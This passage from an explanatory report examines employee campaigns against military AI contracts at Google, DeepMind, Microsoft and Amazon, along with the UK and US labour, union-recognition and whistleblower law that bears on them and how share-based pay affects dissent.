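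Nine influential Google engineers applied stronger pressure than a petition by refusing to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed the air gap before it could compete for secure government work. Boag and colleagues explain that without it, Google would have been at a serious disadvantage in bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The refusal therefore threatened a much larger contract than Maven, the one named in the petition, which many people saw as a trial run for JEDI.

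On 1 June, Greene told employees that Google would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. She said the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to Gizmodo's report of the meeting, as relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

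Few campaigns have such direct evidence that protest changed a decision, though Greene's explanation does not show which part of the backlash mattered most.

### The AI Principles and their removal

A week later, Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the protesters had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Under the principles, Google could arguably have taken on Maven again, since it had always said the software only flagged images for people to check.

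The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, saying it could not be sure that the work would comply with them. It also said it lacked some required government certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

But nobody outside Google could enforce its self-imposed promise. On 4 February 2025 the company removed the list of uses it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Fourteen months later, it accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms.

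Nedzhvetskaya and Tan pointed out this weakness before the change. They observed that protest can lead managers to write down ethical rules and hire more ethicists, but an internal process still lacks independent oversight. They recommended outside arbitrators.

### What happened to Maven after Google left

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won Maven work worth about $50 million. Palantir became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the military had used Maven's algorithms to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

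Google may not have left the project completely at first. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that an unnamed company would take over Google's part and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

The protest therefore changed who did the work, but there is little sign that it held the programme back for long. It could count as a success for employees who signed to avoid helping with drone strikes, but not for those who wanted to prevent AI-assisted targeting. Critics can argue that the work went to companies with fewer reservations. The protest had a larger effect on Google than on Maven, because it made the company wary of defence work for several years, as Nolan recounts.

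### Nimbus, DeepMind and Microsoft

Israel chose Google and Amazon in April 2021 for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to its government. That October, employees of both companies published an anonymous letter in The Guardian calling on their employers to withdraw. They said more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. Anonymity protected the signatories but kept outsiders from checking who they were.

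The campaign grew into No Tech for Apartheid. Google maintained that Nimbus was not meant for classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. But on 12 April 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract showing that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. Four days later, protesters held sit-ins at two Google offices, and Google then fired about 50 people.

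Neither company has withdrawn. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the contract terms barred the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott. Abdalla cites such clauses as one reason staff campaigns have become less successful, since conceding to employees would breach the contract. The *New York Times* later reported that Google's advisers had warned before it signed the contract that its services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. Managers had already considered the main objection, so the protesters could tell them little new except how many people shared it.

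In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the division, asked its leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They argued that military work would violate Google's AI Principles, and wrote that their concern was not about any particular conflict.

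At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. When Time published the story in August, four signatories said they had received no meaningful response. Six months later, Google removed the pledges they had relied on.

Microsoft conceded more. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The report drew on leaked company documents and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Current and former employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting for more than a year. In August they set up camp at the company's headquarters and occupied the office of its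 president, Brad Smith.

Microsoft had announced in May that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired a law firm to review the matter again. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because the company did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to the customer.

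This is good evidence that the leak mattered. The effect of the protests is less clear, though they kept attention on the story and made it harder for Microsoft to ignore. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved its data within days of the August report and planned to store it with Amazon.

The table compares these campaigns with the one over Microsoft's Army headsets. The percentages are approximate and refer to the whole company, except in DeepMind's case.

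| Campaign | Signatures and share of staff | Time from signing to protest | Evidence in the press | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | About 4,000; 5% | About 7 months | Leaked emails about the contract's value and publicity | Google did not renew |
| Microsoft, Army headsets (2019) | 290; 0.2% | About 3 months | The staff letter; the contract was already public | Microsoft kept the contract |
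| Google and Amazon, Nimbus (2021 onwards) | More than 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon; under 0.1% at each | About 5 months | Draft contract and internal warnings, published in 2024 | Both kept the contract |
| Google DeepMind letter (2024) | Nearly 200; 5% of DeepMind | About 3 years after Nimbus | Draft Nimbus contract; later the letter itself | No change to military sales |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 (2025) | More than 1,000 by organisers' count; under 1% | More than 2 years | Leaked documents about a specific use | Microsoft disabled some services |

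The share of staff who signed does not explain the results. About 5 per cent of staff signed each of the Maven and DeepMind letters, while Microsoft acted after a campaign in which less than 1 per cent signed. All five groups objected after the company had signed the contract, so the table cannot show how an earlier protest would have fared.

How much a company stood to lose by giving way fits the outcomes better. Google could let the Maven contract expire, and Microsoft could switch off one unit's services without losing the whole customer. Withdrawing from Nimbus would have meant breaking a large, long-term contract. Both successful campaigns also benefited from leaks that contradicted management or showed a customer breaking the company's rules. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

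### Did the scholars get it right?

Soon after Maven, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argued that AI workers had unusual power over their employers. His paper *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) opens with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that the best thing researchers can do is "vote with their feet", because they are scarce. In 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new AI Principles.

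Belfield's idea of bargaining power resembles leverage, but it also includes how well each side can avoid or absorb its own losses. Belfield applies five factors from labour economics. AI companies' products need constant upkeep and depend on public goodwill, their work requires rare skills, and demand for those skills exceeded supply. AI workers also seemed willing to act together. In a small UK survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

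Some of Belfield's argument has held up. Companies still depend on rare skills, at least among their top researchers, and customers did boycott ChatGPT in 2026 over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Belfield also recognised that the supply of talent could catch up with demand, and that a larger workforce might be less united. Larger workforces do look less united so far. Nolan reported that about 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter against Google's Pentagon deal, from a workforce that had more than doubled since 2018. The share who signed had fallen from about 5 per cent in 2018 to about 0.5 per cent. Employees may have become less committed, but many also did not know about the deal or the letter.

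Belfield's appendix treats staff as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is needed before a situation can change. On this view, AI companies would not take on more military work unless the government, managers and staff all accepted it. Maven's later history shows a problem with this idea, because Google's staff could stop Google from doing the work, but the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier.

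Such a veto weakens quickly as more companies become able to do the work. If five companies could do a job and staff at each had an independent 50 per cent chance of blocking it, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. Protests spread between companies, so the true figure could be higher, but staff at one company can rarely stop a project alone.

Industry-wide campaigns avoid this problem. In December 2016, after Donald Trump had spoken of registering Muslims, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to build databases that would target people by religion or national origin. Boag and colleagues report that Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly opposed a registry before the pledge, and that Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others then made similar commitments. The administration did not pursue the registry. However, the companies gave up very little, because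 nobody had yet offered them a contract.

In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Amazon did not suspend those sales until June 2020, during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers and civil rights groups had spent years building the case against the technology, so Amazon had a ready-made policy to adopt when public pressure rose.

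Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for relying on a few famous campaigns without convincingly explaining why some succeed and others fail. McAlevey's rule about the cost of concessions helps explain the difference, and it fits the cases in the table. But the rule is easy to misuse, because anyone who already knows that a campaign succeeded can conclude that its demand must have cost the company little. A fair test would estimate the cost before the company decides.

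Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examine the grounds on which workers claim a say over an AI system. Some workers are subject to the system, such as delivery drivers whose pay an algorithm sets. Others want control over how the company uses what they have made, and others know how the system works and can warn about it. Of the 25 AI-related actions they studied from 2010 to 2020, ten opposed specific contracts. The Google and Microsoft employees who opposed military contracts mainly claimed a say over how their companies used their work.

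Managers can reply to that argument that the company owns the product. The Unit 8200 case suggests that detailed knowledge is more persuasive. Microsoft acted after reporters described what the customer was storing and the company matched their account to its own records. Staff rarely know this much about a classified system.

A failed protest may also have later effects. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that activism over social issues at a technology company made activism over labour issues, such as pay and job security, more likely there six months to a year later. The paper's explanation is that people who protest together come to trust one another, and the resulting conflict with management pushes them towards organising as workers.

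DeepMind followed this pattern closely. In April 2025, eleven months after the staff letter, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of the lab's London employees were seeking to join a union. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge between the letter and the union drive, which could have caused much of the anger by itself. More generally, unpopular managers could provoke both letters and union drives, and a regression can only partly control for that.

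Abdalla counted 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in US newspapers. Leaks and mild internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 per cent. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Tougher treatment of protesters may have discouraged people, or newspapers may have lost interest.

### Campaigns missing from the record

Much of this research draws on one source, Collective Action in Tech, an archive run by researchers and organisers. It supplied the cases for Boag and colleagues and for Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, and it lists the journal that published *Unlikely Organizers* among those that have used its data. The three studies therefore don't independently confirm one another. The archive's founders built it by searching English-language news for words such as "petition" and "strike" near words such as "employee". By 2020, 58 per cent of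 its entries came from seven American companies, and the public had contributed about 5 per cent. Abdalla ran a separate search but also relied on newspapers.

A petition that 40 people sign and a manager ignores will probably never reach a reporter. If newspapers cover failures less often than successes, campaigns will look more effective than they are. Suppose staff run 100 campaigns and win 10. If reporters cover eight of the successes and 18 of the 90 failures, a researcher relying on press coverage will calculate a success rate of 31 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

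Press coverage also helps campaigns win, which makes the bias harder to correct. Researchers can't assume that unreported petitions would have done as well as reported ones if they had received coverage, because reporters may choose campaigns with better evidence or more influential supporters.

The archive also omits some successes, because it includes an action only if at least two employees took part and tried to reach people outside their own group. That excludes a policy adviser who talks a manager out of a bid, or a lawyer who insists on a limit before anyone signs the contract. The public learned of the ethics review behind Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm competition only because Bloomberg reported it. Companies rarely announce the contracts they decide not to seek, so outsiders can't tell how often a private objection is enough.

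## Unions, labour law and protection from retaliation

Petitions and resignations leave the final decision with managers. Some staff have sought firmer legal support, such as a union that the company must negotiate with, or protection for people who refuse work or report a danger. British and American law both help employees more when they dispute their own working conditions than when they object to their employer's customers.

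### The DeepMind union drive

Staff at Google DeepMind in London began to organise after Google dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance work in February 2025. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an unnamed DeepMind employee complains that Google made the change without input from the lab's safety and responsibility team, then ignored a petition against it from several hundred staff. Many were already uneasy about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. One union supporter told Steinhorn they worried more broadly that AI strengthens authoritarian governments, including that of the United States.

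The organisers joined a technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). In spring 2026, 98 per cent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported seeking recognition, which would make the union their representative in negotiations with the company. Fortune reported that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not held a vote. Some accounts date the members' vote to April, but the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in May.

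On 5 May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked management to recognise them jointly, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that they wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The ZNetwork essay adds a demand for assurances about job losses from automation. Fortune reported that organisers were also considering "research strikes", in which researchers would withhold work on Google's models.

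Google would have to give up much more to meet some of these demands than others. A right of refusal would let objectors move to other work while Google kept the contract, provided enough of their colleagues were willing to work on it. Ending all military use would mean breaking agreements with two governments.

Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which delayed any attempt to force recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesman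 replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn wrote about it.

Accounts also differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", the CWU says over 1,000, and Steinhorn says 1,200. The figures may differ because of rounding or because the sources count different jobs. The CAC will settle the number if the two sides cannot agree.

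### What the unions have to prove

A bargaining unit is the group of workers a union wants to represent. The table follows the official guide, *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications made since 30 October 2026. The last column applies the guide's rules to a unit of 1,000 to 1,200 people.

| Stage | Rule | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the employer | 10 working days to reply, and 20 more if the employer offers to negotiate | Google refused and offered talks |
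| Acceptance by the CAC | At least 10% of the unit must belong to the union | 100 to 120 members |
| Settling the unit | 20 working days to agree; then the CAC has 10 to decide | Determines who can vote |
| Recognition without a ballot | More than half the unit are members, unless the CAC sees a reason to hold a vote | 501 to 601 members |
| Ballot | More votes for than against | No minimum turnout |
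| Bargaining procedure | 30 working days to agree, then 20 more with the CAC's help, after which it can impose one | Covers pay, hours and holidays |

Until April 2026, a union could win the ballot only with a majority of the votes cast and the support of 40 per cent of the whole unit, which at DeepMind would have meant 400 to 480 votes. It also had to show in advance that most workers were likely to support it. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that Parliament has abolished the 40 per cent threshold and the advance test. If only 300 people voted, 151 votes could now win. Steinhorn's sources hope that more than half the office will vote, with good reason, because managers could easily discount a union that only one in eight employees had voted for.

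The newest rules also let the union ask for access to workers as soon as the CAC accepts its application. From then on, neither side may use threats, bribes or undue influence to affect the result. The CAC has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application, and it can extend that period. If Google contested every later stage and nobody extended a deadline, the ballot would probably fall around February 2027.

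Disputes over the bargaining unit often take longer. The same CWU branch is trying to represent the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on whether to include managers, and Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reported that the question had gone to a hearing at the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records 13 decisions on bargaining units, nine of which adopted the union's proposal.

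According to the same report, the CAC received 76 applications for recognition that year. It recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots, while employers and unions reached 19 voluntary agreements.

Unions can fail to win recognition, even at technology companies. In June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union had applied (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). In November staff at Rockstar Games voted against recognition, days after the company released *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026).

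A union that loses a recognition ballot cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years. The same bar applies once the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has accepted an application, even if the union later withdraws it. This could matter at DeepMind because Unite and the CWU made an earlier application concerning Google UK Limited (CAC, *CAC Outcome*, November 2025). If the CAC accepted that application, it may have to decide whether the DeepMind unit is substantially the same as the earlier one.

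Google has been more welcoming to a third union, Prospect. British unions recently gained a legal right of access to workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let Prospect recruit members in its offices, according to Stan (2026), *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. The agreement lets Prospect talk to staff but gives it no right to negotiate for them.

### Pay, hours and holidays

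Even if the unions win the ballot, the law will require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can add other subjects only by agreement. When Google refused recognition in May, a spokesperson already described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on.

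Management is right about the statute. For other purposes, British law defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include the allocation of work, but Parliament chose not to use that definition for compulsory recognition. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* stays within that limit. It asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and does not mention contracts.

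It isn't always clear what the three subjects cover. Jet2, an airline, and its pilots' union went to the Court of Appeal over how far the subjects included the rules for drawing up rosters. A roster at least concerns hours, because it determines when a pilot works. It would be much harder to argue that a sale to the Pentagon does.

Recognition could still help staff who oppose military work. Managers would have to meet the union regularly, and the union could use pay negotiations to also ask for a right of refusal. Google might agree if the alternative were a costly pay dispute or the loss of researchers. But it would have no legal duty to discuss the idea, and even on pay the law requires an employer only to negotiate, not to reach agreement.

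### Could staff strike over a military contract?

A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, so the DeepMind organisers do not have to win their ballot on recognition first. They need a lawful trade dispute, a proper vote among the members they would call on to strike, and notice to the employer. The Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes* explains that a union that fails these tests loses its immunity from being sued. The employer can then ask a court to stop the strike.

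Since 18 February 2026, dismissing someone for taking part in lawful, official industrial action has been automatically unfair, however long the action lasts. Irwin Mitchell's *Trade unions* notes that this protection previously ended after 12 weeks.

Section 244 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 (*Part V Industrial action*) defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects. These include terms and conditions of employment and the allocation of work, but not the employer's choice of customers. The list is longer than the list of subjects for compulsory bargaining, so staff may be able to strike over a right to refuse projects even though Google has no duty to negotiate about it.

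The closest precedent is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977). BBC staff threatened not to transmit the Cup Final to a satellite because viewers in South Africa, then under apartheid, could have watched it. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

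DeepMind's unions could follow that advice by demanding a conscience clause and striking if Google rejected it. They are helped by a later decision from 2003, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that teachers were in a lawful trade dispute when they refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had been told to take back. Their dispute was about what work they had to do, as it would be for researchers who refused to adapt a model for weapons targeting.

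Judges look for the real reason behind a strike. In 1982 Lord Cross warned that a union could not turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer add a term to employment contracts. Parliament also tightened the law that year, having previously required only that a dispute be "connected with" one of the listed subjects.

Telephone engineers refused to connect Mercury, a private competitor to British Telecom, and their union said it feared for members' jobs. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal examined the union's letters and documents and concluded that its main objection was probably to the government's policy of ending the state monopoly.

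In 1998 a judge stopped a strike at University College London Hospital over a privately financed project. According to Old Square Chambers, the judge thought the strike had a "wholly political flavour". The union lost its appeal because it was seeking guarantees about the terms that a future, still unidentified employer would offer.

A strike for an individual right of refusal therefore has a reasonable chance of being lawful, while one to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably does not. The unions have publicly demanded both the right and the cancellation. Google's lawyers could quote the CWU's statement that the workers want to end military use of the company's AI as evidence that the demand for a right of refusal was a pretext. The unions would be in a stronger position if they kept the two campaigns separate, with separate documents and votes.

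If staff on a research strike came to work but withheld their best ideas, Google might struggle to prove it, and the unions might struggle to show that it was having any effect. If staff openly refused part of their duties, English courts would generally let the company reject the rest of their work and pay them nothing.

### Protest and bargaining under US law

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech does not protect them from a private employer, because it restrains only the government. Employees who protest at work rely mainly on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects people who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The Act does not cover supervisors, so many of the senior staff whose objections would have the most influence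 cannot use it.

To be protected, a protest must have some connection to the protesters' interests as employees. In *Eastex v NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a union newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law, although their employer controlled neither. The Court added that the connection could be too weak for protection. In 1953 it had upheld the dismissal of television technicians who gave out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute.

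A protest against a military contract could fall on either side of the line between employees' own work and the company's product. Engineers who object to being made to build weapons are talking about their own work, while those who say that the company's AI will kill civilians are criticising its product, however serious the criticism.

Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Since 1939 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to dismiss workers who occupy the employer's premises. The Act also doesn't normally protect employees who refuse some tasks while being paid for the rest. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the "air gap" in 2018 therefore probably had little legal protection, although they had great leverage.

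US law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The Supreme Court has excluded most business decisions from this duty, although the wording sounds broader than the British list. In *First National Maintenance v NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to drop the customer, but did have to discuss the effects on its employees.

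By the same reasoning, an AI lab would not have to bargain over taking on a customer. A union might still insist on discussing the effects on staff, such as security vetting, transfers, and what happens to those who object. No union can do this for Google's US research staff. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits them as members, but Google does not recognise it as their bargaining representative.

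### Google's dismissals in 2019 and 2024

In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in staff protests. Google said they had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing documents outside their own work. Some of them had been looking into the company's dealings with US Customs and Border Protection because they opposed the agency's treatment of migrants. The next month Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. The notice appeared when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired that advises employers on resisting unions.

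The National Labor Relations Board is the federal agency that enforces the 1935 Act. In December 2020, its officials filed a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully dismissing Spiers and Laurence Berland, who had protested about union rights by organising against the use of IRI. The complaint did not cover the three whose cases centred on their protest about a customer, the border agency.

The officials changed their minds in 2021 under a new acting general counsel, Peter Ohr, and added the other three. This is probably the closest US labour officials have come to treating opposition to a government contract as protected activity. But the general counsel acts as a prosecutor, and only the Board and the courts can decide what the Act means. Hearings began that August, and the case appears to have ended in a private settlement without a ruling on the dismissals.

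During the dispute, a judge ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, its internal campaign against unionisation. In one document, a Google manager described the campaign's aim as convincing employees that "unions suck".

The 2024 dismissals followed sit-ins against Project Nimbus at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. It said each had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings". The organisers replied that some had only watched or had not been there.

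A group of the dismissed employees complained to the US labour board within weeks. They described their protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", because US law would otherwise have given them little protection. The employees who occupied an executive's office had the weakest case. Bystanders had the strongest, because an employer may not punish people it wrongly believes were disruptive during a protected protest. The Board does not appear to have ruled on the complaint. It could not decide any cases for most of 2025, because President Trump had dismissed a member and left it with too few members to act.

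Microsoft similarly dismissed four employees in August 2025 after the protests at its headquarters, but conceded part of their argument a month later.

### Google's limits on internal discussion

The campaign against Project Maven spread through Google's open mailing lists, shared documents and weekly staff meetings. Over the next two years Google restricted all three. In 2019 it tightened its rules on "need-to-know" documents, so that employees could be disciplined for opening files outside their own work. That August it told employees to avoid "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" and gave moderators more power over internal forums. In November it made the weekly company meeting monthly and limited it to products and business.

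Staff also found that Google planned to install a browser tool that would flag calendar invitations sent to more than 100 people. Employees suspected it was meant to detect organising. Google said it was only trying to reduce calendar spam.

Under US law, a company can restrict political argument on its own systems, but it cannot stop employees discussing pay or working conditions. A settlement with the labour board in September 2019 required Google to post a notice reminding staff of that right. But a moderator may see a discussion of a military contract as political even when the engineer who has to do the work sees it as a discussion of working conditions.

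In 2018, a Google employee could find out about a contract by browsing and tell thousands of colleagues the same day. After the 2024 sit-ins, Pichai told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Changes since 2018 probably help explain why so many DeepMind researchers had not heard of the Pentagon deal a week after the press reported it.

### What whistleblower laws protect

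Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to set up channels for raising concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed. They also wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to forbid staff from criticising them over risks.

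California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The law has three gaps that matter for risky contracts. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition also expressly leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This part of the law would probably not protect an employee who reported that a lawful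 Pentagon programme was likely to kill hundreds of people by mistake.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill might well cover a warning that a model was too unreliable to choose targets, but not an objection to letting even a reliable model choose them.

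Employees of defence contractors already have a similar protection that has received less attention in the debate about AI. US law forbids these companies from punishing staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a Pentagon contract. The law protects reports to approved recipients, such as Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, but not to newspapers. It has exceptions for intelligence work, and classified information must stay within authorised channels.

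The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in specified areas, such as product safety and data protection, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Someone in Paris could safely report that a lab had skipped a required safety test on a general model, but would have no breach of the Act to report if an army then used a version of that model to select targets.

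Britain is outside the EU, and its rules are more useful to DeepMind's London staff. They protect a worker who reveals information in the public interest and reasonably believes that it shows a danger to anyone's health or safety, in Britain or abroad, even if the danger doesn't come from anything illegal. A researcher could tell managers that tests showed a model misidentifying civilians, and claim compensation if the company retaliated. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter, and the protection doesn't apply if the disclosure is itself a crime, as leaking official secrets often is.

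All these laws protect reporting. An employee who reports a danger and then refuses to work on the project usually needs separate legal protection for the refusal. Some laws protect people who refuse to break the law, but these laws do not help when the contract is lawful.

British discrimination law might protect employees who refuse military work on principle. It covers serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and a tribunal might accept pacifism or a firm objection to autonomous weapons. An employer that required everyone to do military work would then have to show that the requirement was a proportionate way to meet a real business need. A large lab with plenty of civilian projects could find that hard. Even a successful claim would excuse only the person who brought it, and the company could give the work to someone else.

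## How shares and exit agreements affect dissent

Even employees whom the law protects from dismissal may have a lot to lose by objecting, because AI labs pay much of their staff's income in shares. Employees who leave lose the shares they have yet to earn, and those who already own shares have a reason to protect the company's value. A company can also attach conditions to shares that keep former employees quiet. But once employees have sold their shares, the money can make it easier to resign.

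### How the labs pay in shares

Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares, usually by staying for a set time. Suppose a researcher joins a lab and is promised $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. After one year, the researcher owns $1 million in shares and would forfeit the other $3 million by leaving. The company normally fixes the number of shares at the start, so if the share price triples during that first year, leaving at the end of it would forfeit $9 million.

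Employees who own shares cannot always sell them. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so Google's staff can generally sell as soon as their shares vest. Staff of an unlisted company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. In a smaller sale earlier that year, Anthropic reportedly let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each.

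Managers decide whether to hold a tender offer and who may take part, which gives them some power over former employees. That power ends when the company lists on a stock exchange, though a lock-up agreement then usually stops staff from selling for several months.

### What people forfeit by leaving

Unvested shares keep people in their jobs, at least for a while. In *The Option to Quit*, Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep (2018) studied US companies that gave large grants of stock options to ordinary employees. At first, fewer people left after a grant. To check that the options were the cause, the researchers used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options. But in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen, so the grants mostly delayed departures.

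Unvested shares can defuse a protest even if they only delay a resignation. An employee who waits a year for shares to vest will resign long after the company has signed the contract and reporters have lost interest.

Unvested shares deter employees from resigning in protest more than from leaving for a better job. A rival that badly wants a researcher can offer new shares to replace the forfeited ones, but someone who leaves the industry on principle has no new employer to do that. A grant may therefore strongly deter employees from resigning over a weapons contract even if it does little to stop competitors from hiring the company's top researchers.

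Rapid growth in a company's value further raises the cost of leaving. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in late May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, and $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. Allowing for the new money raised in the listing, shares promised in May had gained roughly 45 per cent in six months. Employees who joined in earlier years have gained far more, and those who still have unvested shares from that time would lose the most by leaving.

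In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its requirement that new employees work for six months before any shares vest, in order to attract recruits. The change also means that someone who discovers an objectionable contract in their first months can leave with some vested shares.

### What a contract does to the value of a stake

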